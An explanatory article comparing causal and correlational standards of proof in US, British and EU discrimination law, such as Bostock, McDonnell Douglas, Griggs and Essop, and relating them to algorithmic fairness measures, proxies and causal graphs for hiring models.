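# Causal and correlational evidence in discrimination law and algorithmic fairness

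## Discrimination claims and the language of cause and effect

Discrimination law restricts the reasons for which employers, lenders, landlords and schools may turn people away, and some of the rules they use to do so. Most of it predates machine learning, but it also applies when a statistical model ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Lawyers in these cases mostly argue about causes, such as whether an employer rejected a woman because of her sex, or whether a certain rule produced the gap between two groups. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the branch of computer science that studies how automated decisions affect different groups, have more often compared rates, such as the shares of women and men a model accepts. The same system can be discriminatory under one approach and not under the other.

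### Direct and indirect discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, that the law forbids as a basis for certain decisions. Britain lists nine in a single statute, the *Equality Act 2010*: race, sex, sexual orientation, age, disability, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. The United States has no single list. Its federal statutes cover separate sectors, as the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* explains, and their lists differ. Marital status is protected in lending, for example, but not under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main employment statute. A claim therefore always starts from a protected attribute and a contested decision, which is the refusal, dismissal, price or score that the claimant challenges.

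Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. The British government's notes to the *Equality Act 2010* give the example of an employer who hires a man rather than a woman because she assumes that women lack the strength for the job. In another example, an employer rejects a white man with an African-sounding name because she wrongly thinks he is black. This is also direct race discrimination, because the test is the part race played in the employer's reasons, whatever the applicant's actual race.

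Indirect discrimination (in the US, disparate impact) means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. In an example from the *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010), a woman has to leave her job because all staff must work a shift pattern that she cannot combine with looking after her children. Women more often have childcare responsibilities, so the rule puts them at a disadvantage, and the employer has discriminated unless it can justify the pattern. Indirect discrimination does not require an intent to harm. Acas, the British workplace advisory body, gives the example of a firm that advertises a senior sales post only to its own staff, as it always does, when all the staff who could apply happen to be men.

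### The decision that nobody sees

A correlation is a pattern in what happened, such as women getting fewer of the jobs. A causal effect is a difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if one stated thing had been different. The standard way to make this definition precise comes from statistics, and *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) is the classic exposition.

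Let Y be the hiring decision for one applicant (1 for an offer, 0 for a rejection) and A the attribute (1 for a woman, 0 for a man). The applicant has two potential outcomes, the decision she would get if A = 1 and the decision she would get if A = 0. The causal effect of A on the decision is the first minus the second. If the employer rejects her as a woman but would have hired her as a man, the effect is −1. If it would have rejected her either way, the effect is 0.

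Only one of the two decisions ever takes place. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and better records cannot solve it. For example, a ten-year-old who spends the year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one. Anyone can flick a light switch on and then off to compare the results, but the comparison assumes that nothing else relevant in the room changed in between. That assumption is harder to justify for applicants and hiring rounds.

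Statisticians therefore give up on the single person and estimate an average over many. The average causal effect is

P(Y=1|do(A=1)) − P(Y=1|do(A=0))

and the raw difference, which anybody can compute from a spreadsheet of past decisions, is

P(Y=1|A=1) − P(Y=1|A=0).

The vertical bar means "given that". The raw difference is the success rate among people who happen to have A = 1 minus the rate among those who happen to have A = 0. The do() in the first expression stands for an intervention in which A is set to 1 for everybody in an imagined population, everything that depends on A changes with it, and the rest stays the same. This gives one success rate, and setting A to 0 in the same way gives the other. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in a causal model, which gives each variable a formula in terms of other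 variables plus some random noise. The intervention do(A=1) replaces the formula for A with the fixed value 1, and the variables that depend on A change accordingly.

It is not obvious what it could mean to set a person's sex or race to another value. Holland himself thought that race and gender could not be causes, while Mossé and colleagues think that they can. The notation is useful either way, because anyone who uses it to make a causal claim has to say what change they are imagining.

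The two quantities come apart whenever the groups would have fared differently anyway. If the effect is the same for everyone, Holland shows, then the raw difference equals the causal effect plus a second term: the gap that would have remained between the two groups had both been under the same condition. Random assignment makes that second term vanish, apart from chance, which is why experiments are so persuasive. Without it there is no general reason to expect zero. (Holland's name for the raw difference is the "prima facie causal effect". It has no connection with the lawyer's prima facie case, which is enough initial evidence to oblige the other side to answer.)

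An average effect can also hide discrimination against individuals, which matters more in court than in most sciences. Suppose one manager rejects women for being women and another, with just as many posts to fill, rejects men for being men. The average effect of sex across the firm may be zero, even though both sets of rejected applicants have a grievance. Holland points out that when effects vary a great deal from person to person, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to the one person of interest.

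### Three ways for the figures to mislead

A causal graph shows each variable as a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first variable affects the second. Three small patterns account for most of the problems. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) illustrates all three with job applicants whose political beliefs may or may not affect their chances.

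A **confounder** influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so creates a correlation that is not causal. In the example it is family wealth. Richer applicants lean conservative and also attend better-known universities, which employers like. In a graph, wealth has one arrow to politics and another to the hiring decision. In an invented case, a firm has 100 conservative applicants, 80 of them from well-off families, and 100 liberal applicants, 20 of them well-off. The firm never learns anyone's politics. It picks half of the well-off applicants and a tenth of the others, which gives 42 of the conservatives and 18 of the liberals, a raw difference of 24 percentage points. An intervention that made all 200 applicants conservative would not change their families' wealth, so the firm would pick 60 of them, or 30 percent. It would pick the same 60 if they were all made liberal, so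 the average causal effect of politics is zero.

A **mediator** is a variable through which a cause acts on the outcome. In one of Acas's examples, an advertisement for a salesperson demands ten years in retail, which few 25-year-olds can have. Age affects years of experience, and experience affects who is shortlisted, so the arrows form a chain. A mediator does not bias the raw difference as a confounder does, because the chain is a genuine route by which age keeps young applicants from getting the job, and the average causal effect as written above includes it. Comparing only applicants with equal experience can hide this effect. Among people with ten years in retail, younger and older applicants may do equally well, which makes age seem to have no effect.

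Both answers are right, but they answer different questions. The direct effect is the part of an attribute's effect that does not pass through the mediators, and the indirect effect is the part that does. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) explains that measuring the direct effect requires blocking every other path, for instance by giving the mediator the same value for everybody.

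These terms don't quite match the legal categories of direct and indirect discrimination. Acas describes an employer who is prejudiced against Poles and avoids recruiting from a postcode where many Poles live. The postcode is a proxy, a variable that stands in for a protected attribute. Acas classes this as indirect discrimination, and in a causal graph the effect does pass through the address, but the employer's reason looks much like one for direct discrimination.

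A direct effect does not establish fault either. Binkyte and colleagues hold that an effect along the direct path is always discriminatory and cannot be justified. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (Traag and Waltman, 2022) defines bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, so a justified direct effect is not bias. The statutes are closer to Traag and Waltman's definition. British law lets an employer defend direct age discrimination as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Title VII allows hiring by sex, religion or national origin, but not by race, where the job really requires it (govinfo, *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*).

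A **collider** is a variable influenced by two others, and selecting cases on it creates a false correlation between them. Binkyte and colleagues imagine that the data on past hiring come mostly from trade union records. Liberals are likelier to be active in a union, and so are people who got the job, which makes union activity a collider. If a firm hires exactly half of 100 liberal applicants and half of 100 conservative applicants, the records might include everyone hired, 30 of the rejected liberals and 10 of the rejected conservatives. In those records, 50 of 80 liberals (63 percent) and 50 of 60 conservatives (83 percent) were hired. The firm would appear to prefer conservatives by about 20 percentage points, only because more of the rejected conservatives are missing from the records.

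The medical review *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (2022) points out that confounders and colliders call for opposite remedies. An analyst can bias the result by failing to hold a confounder constant or by holding a collider constant, so it is bad advice to control for every available variable.

Worse, observational data (records of decisions as they were made, without an experiment) often can't show which causal pattern is the true one. In the example of the 42 conservatives and 18 liberals, if political belief influences wealth instead of the reverse, perhaps because conservatives choose better-paid work, then wealth is a mediator that an intervention on politics would change, and the average causal effect is the full 24 points. The records are the same in both cases. The central concern about causal approaches to fairness in *Causal Humility* (2026) is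 that their conclusions can depend heavily on assumptions about the graph, and that people can give a causal finding more authority than the support for those assumptions justifies.

### Demographic parity

The best-known fairness test for algorithms avoids the graph altogether. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, whatever the reasons for any difference. In symbols,

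P(Y=1|A=1) = P(Y=1|A=0)

which is to say that the raw difference is zero. There is no do() anywhere in it. It is a statement about correlation, and so it inherits everything in the examples above: the firm that never learned anyone's politics fails the test by 24 points.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how a test that compares rates between groups can err in both directions. The test will flag a model whose decisions correlate with gender, even if this is only because gender correlates with a legitimate qualification such as education. It will pass a model that favours a group on one feature and marks it down on another if the two biases cancel and the rates come out equal, although the model applies different logic to different people. Carey and Wu say such measures are popular because they are relatively easy to calculate and enforce.

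The raw gap is still useful. People can compute it without agreeing on a causal graph, and American disparate impact cases commonly begin with it. *PopResume* (2026), a study of AI systems that screen résumés, rightly notes that the gap in selection rates shows that a disparity exists but not what caused it.

### The two links

Where the law requires a cause, it may require either of two, and they are not interchangeable.

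In a direct claim, the link runs from the attribute to the decision. Title VII forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". In a 2020 decision quoted by Mossé and colleagues, the US Supreme Court read these words as a test of but-for cause, meaning a factor without which the outcome would not have happened. The British Act also uses "because of". In the notation above, a direct claim is about do(A), or whether the decision would change if the woman's sex were changed.

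In an indirect claim, the alleged cause is a practice and the effect is a disparity between groups. The same section of Title VII requires the complaining party to show a particular employment practice that "causes a disparate impact". The comparison varies the employer's rule rather than the person's sex: it sets the gap between women and men under the rule against the gap there would be without it. Each gap is a raw difference, so the causal claim includes a correlation. A demographic parity figure can supply the first gap, but the claimant also needs the second, which is counterfactual. If women would have left the firm at the same higher rate under any rota, the shift pattern did not cause the disparity, however wide it is.

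## Proving that a protected attribute caused a decision

How much a claimant must prove in a direct claim under Title VII depends on how courts read the words "because of". The leading authority is the Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), which decided three cases together. In each, an employee alleged that the employer had fired them for being gay or transgender.

### Changing the employee's sex

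Gerald Bostock worked in child welfare for a county in Georgia and lost his job soon after he joined a gay softball league. Title VII does not mention sexual orientation, so he had to show that the county had fired him because of his sex. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote for the majority, read "because of" as but-for cause. A court applies this test by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but keeps a woman who is also attracted to men and whom it regards as otherwise alike, then he would have kept his job as a woman. His sex is therefore a but-for cause of his dismissal.

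An event can have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, both errors are but-for causes of the crash. On the majority's reasoning, Bostock lost his job both because he was a man and because he was attracted to men, and the county could not escape liability by pointing to the second cause. Gorsuch relied on *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), in which a company hired men with young children but refused to hire women with young children. A woman rejected under that policy would probably have told her friends it was because she was a mother. People tend to name the main or most informative cause, but Title VII requires only that sex be one of the but-for causes.

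Whether Bostock's sex caused his firing depends on what stays the same when his sex is changed. Krishnamurthi and Salib explain in *Bostock and Conceptual Causation* that the majority worked with two facts, that Bostock is a man and that he is attracted to men. Changing only the first gives a woman attracted to men, whom the county would have kept. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, treated sexual orientation as a separate characteristic that Title VII does not cover. On that view, Bostock remains gay when his sex is changed, which gives a lesbian, whom the county would presumably have fired too. The but-for test does not determine which comparison is right. The majority chose the first because an employer cannot apply a rule against gay employees without relying on each employee's sex. In its example, a model employee brings a wife to the office party, and whether an employer with such a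 rule fires the employee depends entirely on the employee's sex.

The majority also refused to compare men and women as groups, because Title VII protects "any individual". An employer who fires Hannah for being too unfeminine and Bob for being too unmasculine has broken the law twice. A court can therefore find discrimination even when group figures show no difference between the sexes. For example, a hypothetical firm employs 100 men and 100 women, five of each are gay, and it fires those ten people. It fires 5 percent of each sex, so demographic parity holds. The average causal effect of sex is also zero if each person's attraction to men or to women stays fixed, because the firm would fire 100 people if everyone were a man (those attracted to men) and 100 if everyone were a woman (those attracted to women). But each of the ten would have kept the job if only their own sex had been different,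 so each has a claim.

American law also requires the employer to have discriminated intentionally, though not necessarily out of ill will. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more than men into the pension fund because women live longer on average. The statistic appeared to be accurate. Nobody accused the employer of hostility, but it still lost, because any one woman might die as early as a man, and she would have paid less if she had been a man.

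### But-for cause and motivating factors

The but-for test applies beyond Title VII. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the Supreme Court required it for claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), for claims that an employer retaliated against someone for complaining of discrimination. *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) concerned section 1981 of the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which forbids race discrimination in making contracts. According to the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*, the plaintiff in such a case must show that race was a but-for cause, and this burden stays the same throughout the lawsuit.

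In 1991, Congress added an easier route for ordinary Title VII claims about hiring, firing or promotion. The claimant can win by showing that the attribute was a "motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the employer.

Suppose a manager offers a job to everybody who scores at least 70 in an interview, but takes five points off every woman's score. A woman who earned 72 ends up with 67 and gets no offer. Her sex was a but-for cause of the rejection, because a man with the same interview would have got the job. Another woman earned 60 and ends up with 55. Her sex was not a but-for cause, because a man who earned 60 would also have been rejected, but it was a motivating factor in how the manager assessed her. Title VII gives her a claim on that basis. If the employer proves that it would have rejected her anyway, the court can declare that the employer broke the law, order it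 to stop and make it pay her legal fees, but cannot award her damages or the job. If the manager had deducted the five points for age instead, an applicant in her position would lose altogether under *Gross*.

### Proof without direct evidence

Few managers write down that they are marking women down. Since *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), American courts have used a three-step procedure for claimants who have only circumstantial evidence. The Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025) restates it:

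1. The claimant makes a prima facie case. She can do this by showing that she applied for an available job, that she was qualified, and that the employer rejected her in circumstances that suggest discrimination.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for the rejection.
3. The claimant gets the chance to show that this reason is a pretext, either by persuading the court that a discriminatory reason is more likely or by showing that the employer's explanation is not believable.

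The *McDonnell Douglas* test works by elimination. The first step rules out the most common innocent explanations for a rejection, that there was no vacancy or that the applicant was not qualified. At the second step, the employer must give its reason, so that the claimant doesn't have to refute every reason an employer might have had. If the claimant then discredits that reason, the court can reasonably infer discrimination. Correlations can help at this point, and in *McDonnell Douglas* itself the Court thought that statistics on the employer's hiring might help to show whether the refusal fitted a general pattern. But the employer only has to state its reason, and the claimant bears the burden throughout of persuading the court that the employer discriminated.

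Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for the agency that runs Ohio's juvenile prisons. The agency turned her down for a promotion and gave the post to a lesbian woman, then demoted her and gave her old job to a gay man. The lower courts rejected her claim at the first step because they required members of a majority group to show, in addition to the usual facts, "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was the unusual one that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that extra requirement, again because the statute protects individuals, and sent her case back to the lower courts to judge by the ordinary standard.

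Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Gorsuch, wrote separately to criticise the whole procedure. He objected that it has no basis in the text of Title VII and that its third step can demand too much. A claimant can have a good claim even if the employer's stated reason was genuine, as long as a discriminatory reason also contributed to the decision. The woman who earned 60 is an example, because her low score was a real reason for rejecting her. Thomas also pointed out that judges now mostly use the procedure at summary judgment, when they decide whether a case needs a trial. At that stage a claimant should only have to show a genuine dispute about the facts, not prove that the employer's reason was false.

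The Court has so far left the *McDonnell Douglas* procedure unchanged. In January 2026 it refused a petition to overrule the case (JD Supra, *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas*), and in October it declined another request to revisit it (Law360, *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*).

### The British and European tests

The classic British case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council gave free entry to its swimming pool to anyone who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 61 had to pay when a woman of 61 did not. This was direct sex discrimination because he would have swum for free but for his sex, and the council's good intentions made no difference. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, stress that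 intention is irrelevant to direct discrimination in Britain and contrast this with American law. For an explicit rule, the two differ less than this suggests, because the employer in *Manhart* was also liable despite meaning well. The difference matters more when a system relies on an attribute without anyone having decided that it should.

British courts require a protected attribute to have had a significant influence on the outcome, though it need not have been the main cause. This excludes some but-for causes. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) discusses *B v A*, in which a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that she would not have lost her job but for being a woman. The tribunal held that the break-up was the reason for the dismissal and that her sex was only part of the background. The significant-influence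 test may also help claimants who could not meet a but-for test, because a poorer score can itself count as less favourable treatment. On that basis, the woman whose score fell from 60 to 55 could complain about the lost points.

The larger difference is in the burden of proof. Under the EU's equality directives, once a claimant has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the respondent has to prove that there was none. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* has a similar rule. In the United States, the employer only has to give a reason for its decision. If the evidence about that reason is evenly balanced, the claimant loses in the United States, but the employer loses in the EU and Britain once the burden has shifted. This difference could decide a case about a model whose operator cannot explain its scores.

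### Why require a cause?

One reason to require proof of causation is that employers are responsible for their own decisions, but not for advantages and disadvantages among applicants that they did nothing to create. The firm in the previous section that picked 42 conservatives and 18 liberals never learned anyone's politics, and the gap came from family wealth. If politics were a protected attribute and the gap were enough for a direct discrimination claim, the firm would be liable for something it had not done.

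A direct discrimination claim belongs to an individual, so group figures alone can't settle it. If a firm fires five gay men and five lesbians for being gay, its figures for men and women are equal, but it has wronged all ten. Conversely, a woman turned down by a firm that hires hardly any women may simply have done badly at the interview. Gorsuch noted that Congress could have focused on groups by forbidding employers to prefer one sex over the other, but it wrote about individuals instead.

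People also fear quotas. If an imbalance alone made an employer liable, the safest policy would be to hire to meet numerical targets, which means deciding by race and sex. Title VII expressly does not require employers to give any group preferential treatment to correct an imbalance.

Montgomery County in Maryland changed its admissions policy for four selective middle schools to take account of poverty levels at the schools applicants came from, and the share of Asian American pupils fell. A group of parents alleged that the policy was designed to have this effect. The lower courts dismissed their case because Asian American pupils' share of places was still no lower than their share of applicants. The parents reply that under this benchmark officials could set racial targets, meet them, and never face an inquiry into their intentions. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether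 people who challenge a race-neutral policy must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination (ABC News, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026). The parents have a point about the figures, because comparing a group's share of places with its share of applicants cannot show how many of its members would have got in under a different policy.

The main objection to requiring a cause is that much discrimination will go unproved. If 100 women apply to the manager who takes five points off every woman, he might make offers to 20 and reject ten others who would have got one without the deduction. A good enough statistical study might detect the ten missing offers, but it could not identify which of the 80 rejected women should have had them. Each has a one in eight chance of being among the ten, so the manager would probably have rejected any given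 one of them anyway. Civil courts generally decide on what is more likely than not, so all 80 could fail to prove but-for cause, although ten of them lost a job because of their sex. The Supreme Court took a similar view of group evidence in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), when it upheld a death sentence because a study of racial disparities in Georgia did not prove that race had affected that case.

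Plaintiffs also have difficulty finding someone to compare themselves with, especially when the employer holds the files. Law360's *Justices Turn Away Mexican American Teacher's Bias Suit* reports that in November 2026 the Court declined to hear the case of a teacher who had lost because he hadn't shown that teachers of other races were treated better.

These serious problems are mostly problems of proof, and removing the causal requirement would be a crude way to solve them. It would treat all 80 women as if they had lost a job to discrimination, and hold liable the firm whose gap came from family wealth. The motivating-factor rule and the European burden of proof are better solutions because they keep the causal requirement but make it easier to meet. Neither helps much when a woman never finds out that the manager changed her score.

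### A model that takes sex as an input

Now replace the manager with a model that scores applications. Suppose that sex is one of its inputs and that, after training on past decisions, it gives every woman five points less than a man with the same application. Anybody with access to the model can change the entry from "woman" to "man", leave everything else alone and run it again. The score of the woman who got 67 rises to 72 and she passes. Repeating this for all 80 rejected women identifies the ten who lost an offer, which no statistical study of the manager could do. (Whether changing one entry is the same as imagining her as a man is a separate and disputed question.)

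The employer may reply that the deduction makes the model more accurate. *Manhart* suggests that this is no defence, since the pension fund's figures on life expectancy were accurate too. The EU's Court of Justice took the same approach in *Test-Achats* (2011). As Weerts and colleagues explain, it ruled out using sex to set insurance premiums even though sex helps to predict claims.

However, a model can have access to a protected attribute without discriminating. Sargeant and Magnusson point out that British law has no general ban on knowing or considering one. Direct discrimination also requires less favourable treatment, so a model that uses sex to improve its predictions without treating anyone worse may be lawful. They add that Britain has no legal guidance on using protected attributes in automated decisions, so developers must judge the risk themselves.

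According to Weerts and colleagues, most scholars have assumed that a developer in the United States avoids disparate treatment by leaving protected attributes out of a model, as long as nobody has deliberately picked other variables to disadvantage a group.

### When a proxy counts as the attribute

A model's predictions can correlate with a protected attribute, such as sex, even if that attribute isn't one of its inputs. If other inputs correlate with sex, and sex correlates with whatever the model predicts, the model can learn from those inputs much of the pattern it would have learned from sex. The legal question is when relying on such proxies amounts to relying on the attribute itself.

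In *Bostock*, Gorsuch imagined an application form with a single box for anyone who is either black or Catholic. An employer who rejects everyone who ticks it violates Title VII, even without learning any applicant's race or religion, because the rule makes hiring depend on them. The example is easy because race and religion are written into the rule, whereas most proxies are only correlated with a protected attribute.

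A recent American decision shows that a correlation between a protected attribute and the reason for a decision may be weak evidence that the attribute caused it. Christian Brothers Automotive, a chain of repair shops, grants franchises only to Christians, and it turned down Evan Domanic, who is Jewish by both ethnicity and religion. He sued under section 1981, which covers race but not religion. In *Domanic v. Christian Brothers Automotive Corporation*, Judge Duncan (2026), writing for a federal appeals court, rejected the argument that discrimination against Jews is always racial. The company's franchisees included at least two ethnic Jews who were Christians, and there was no evidence that the policy was a cover for ethnic discrimination. Under the but-for test, Domanic's ethnicity also made no difference if his faith is held fixed, because the company would have refused a non-Christian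 of any other ethnicity.

Weerts and colleagues argue that under European law, a decision can be directly discriminatory in itself if it rests on a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute. The standard example is pregnancy, which the Court of Justice treated as inseparable from sex in *Dekker* (1990). The classification matters because an employer can try to justify indirect discrimination but generally not direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues say the claimant has to show both that the criterion can stand in for the attribute (proxy capacity) and that the model used it to her disadvantage (proxy use).

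**Proxy capacity.** British courts require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected attribute, though it need not disadvantage everyone who has the attribute. The pool's pension-age rule met this test because it disadvantaged men aged 60 to 64 and no women. The Court of Justice is less strict. In *WABE* (2021) it held that a ban on all visible political, philosophical and religious signs at work was not direct discrimination, since anyone may have a religion or belief. A ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination because some religions require a head covering, even though the ban would also affect someone wearing a large political badge.

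Weerts and colleagues suggest that a deterministic link connects these cases, meaning that the criterion would not apply to the person but for the attribute. The man of 61 would have reached pension age if he had been a woman. They acknowledge that no court has stated this explicitly. The but-for question also cannot separate direct from indirect discrimination by itself. A woman who is too short for a job with a minimum height might well have been tall enough as a man, yet the Court of Justice treated a height rule for Greek police recruits as indirect discrimination in 2017. Short men fail such a rule too, so a test of exact correspondence between the criterion and the attribute explains that case better.

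The strength of a correlation does not settle whether a variable is inextricably linked to a protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues examined a well-known dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. They used mutual information, a measure that is 0 when one variable reveals nothing about another and 1 when the two are interchangeable. The best candidate for a proxy for sex was each person's relationship to the head of the household, which scored only 0.271. But of the 19,716 people listed as husbands, all but one were male. Because "husband" is a gendered word, the entry would also be different if the person's sex were different. All 23 people whose native country was Laos were in the Asian and Pacific Islander category, but Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept this perfect correlation as an inextricable link. The number of people is tiny, and the Court of Justice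 held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin.

Models can also combine several inputs into a proxy. A person's school and age may each reveal little about their sex. But if the school used to admit only boys, everyone who went there and is over a certain age may be a man. To look for such combinations, Weerts and colleagues propose training a second model, of the same type as the first, to predict the protected attribute from the inputs. However, the more combinations someone tries, the more will match the attribute by chance.

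A model may have access to a proxy for a protected attribute without relying on it. For example, a photograph usually contains enough information to predict skin colour, but a face recognition system trained on photographs does not necessarily use that information to anyone's disadvantage. The basic test is to change the proxy and see whether the score or decision improves. If a hiring model marks down a CV containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", an analyst can remove the word and run the CV again. Weerts and colleagues would require the proxy to have a significant influence on the outcome, the same threshold they apply to other direct claims.

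Proving that skin colour caused a decision is much harder when the model uses images, because the analyst would need pictures that differ only in skin colour. The common alternative is a saliency map, which marks the pixels that affect the prediction most. It can show that a person's face affects the prediction, but not whether the effect comes from skin colour or another feature of the face.

Many of the proxies that worry people will fail the capacity test. A postcode in a segregated city may predict race well, but a model that gives lower scores to applicants from that postcode also disadvantages residents of other races, so the correspondence is not exact. Unless there is evidence that somebody chose the postcode because of race, a rejected applicant will usually have to bring an indirect discrimination claim, and the employer can try to justify using the postcode.

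## Proving that a practice caused a group disparity

An applicant who claims indirect discrimination has to show that marking down people from certain postcodes puts her racial group at a disadvantage, but she does not have to prove that race caused her own rejection.

A direct claim against the firm that picked 42 conservatives and 18 liberals would fail, because the firm never learned anyone's politics. But its preference for the universities that richer people tend to go to caused the entire gap of 24 percentage points. If it had dropped that preference and picked 30 percent of applicants from rich and poor families alike, it would have taken 30 conservatives and 30 liberals. If the law protected political belief, the liberals could bring an indirect claim, and their main evidence would be the same correlation that is misleading in a direct claim.

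### From *Griggs* to "robust causality"

American courts have heard such claims since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high school diploma and two aptitude tests for its better jobs. According to the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of black men. White employees hired before these requirements were doing the same jobs well without a diploma. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful regardless of the company's intent, because they kept black workers out and nobody had shown that they had much to do with job performance.

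*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made disparate-impact claims harder to win. At salmon canneries in Alaska, most of the unskilled cannery workers were nonwhite and most employees in better-paid jobs were white. An appeals court found this contrast sufficient for a prima facie case. The Supreme Court disagreed, because companies don't recruit accountants and engineers from among cannery workers, and because the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused the imbalance. The workers also had to disprove the employer's justification.

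Congress reversed that last point in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but kept the need for a specific practice. (There is one exception. If a claimant shows that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the process as a single practice.) A Title VII claim now has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
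2. The employer shows business necessity, meaning that the practice is job-related and needed.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller group disparity, which the employer refuses to adopt.

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court also allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but it made the first step sound more demanding. A charity that helped black families in Dallas find homes in white suburbs sued over the way a state agency awarded tax credits for low-income housing. The agency had approved credits for 49.7 percent of the proposed homes in areas less than a tenth white, but for only 37.4 percent in areas at least nine-tenths white. The Court called for "robust causality"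 so that defendants would not have to answer for racial disparities they did not create. The charity lost when the case went back to the trial court, because it had challenged the agency's use of its discretion as a whole and had not isolated a practice that explained the figures.

It is unclear whether a defendant's policy must have caused the underlying difference between groups or only a disparity in whom the policy affects. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), a trailer park in Virginia required every adult resident to prove that they were in the country legally. About 36 percent of Latinos in the state were undocumented, compared with 4 percent of everyone else. The trial judge thought the policy hurt the plaintiffs because of their immigration status, not because they were Latino. The appeals court sent the case back, reasoning that a policy about ten times as likely to affect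 one group causes a disparity whatever the reason for the difference. A year later, another appeals court rejected a claim against landlords near Dallas who refused tenants with housing vouchers, partly because the landlords' policy had not caused most voucher holders to be black.

The Dallas reading is too strict. A disparity usually has several but-for causes, as does a crash between two careless drivers. Black workers in North Carolina missed out on Duke Power's better jobs because of both the company's requirements and the state's segregated schools. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though it did not run the schools.

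### Pass rates that nobody could explain

Britain's Supreme Court faced the same problem in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). The Home Office, the interior ministry, required its civil servants to pass a Core Skills Assessment before applying for promotion to certain grades. A consultant's report in 2010 found that black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3 percent of the white candidates' rate, so if half of the white candidates had passed, about a fifth of the minority candidates would have. Candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37.4 percent of the younger candidates' rate. Gaps this large would arise by chance about one time in a thousand, and nobody could identify their cause.

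The Court of Appeal had held that the claimants needed to show why the test disadvantaged their group. Lady Hale, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, held that they did not. The *Equality Act* requires a causal link between the practice and the disadvantage, but its wording does not require claimants to explain that link. The reasons for a disadvantage vary widely. For example, women are on average shorter than men and do more of the childcare. Neither fact is unlawful, and the employer need not have caused either, but a height rule or a shift pattern can still put women at a disadvantage at work because of them.

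Each claimant must also have suffered the disadvantage personally, which in *Essop* meant failing the test. The employer can defeat a claim by showing that the claimant failed for an unrelated reason, such as turning up late or not preparing.

The Court decided the case together with that of Naeem, a Muslim prison chaplain. The Prison Service paid chaplains more the longer they had served. Until 2002 it had put only Christian chaplains on a salary, because there were too few Muslim prisoners to warrant a salaried post, so Muslim chaplains had shorter service and lower average pay. The Court held that the Prison Service had to justify the pay scale even though the reason for the disparity was innocent. Naeem lost because the Prison Service was able to justify it.

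*Essop* suggests that claimants in discrimination cases sometimes need to prove only a correlation. Formally, the law required a causal link from the test to the disadvantage, but that link needed no proof because people who failed the test could not apply for promotion. The claimants only had to show that minority and older candidates failed more often, which is a correlation. They did not have to rule out confounders such as schooling or type of previous work. This standard is close to a demographic parity test, except that it applies to one identified practice and the employer may justify the gap.

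The shortcut works for a pass mark because it is clear what would happen without the pass mark. When a recruiter sees a score alongside a CV, a cover letter and a referee's opinion, older applicants may get lower scores and fewer interviews even if the recruiter ignored the scores. A claimant therefore needs separate evidence that the scores affected the recruiter's decisions.

### The federal retreat

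Since 2025 the US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law. President Trump's Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of statutes and regulations to the extent that they include disparate impact liability, according to a Federal Trade Commission policy statement. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids organisations that receive federal money to discriminate by race, colour or national origin. The Supreme Court had already barred private suits under those rules in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so individuals lost no right to sue, but nobody is left to enforce the rules.

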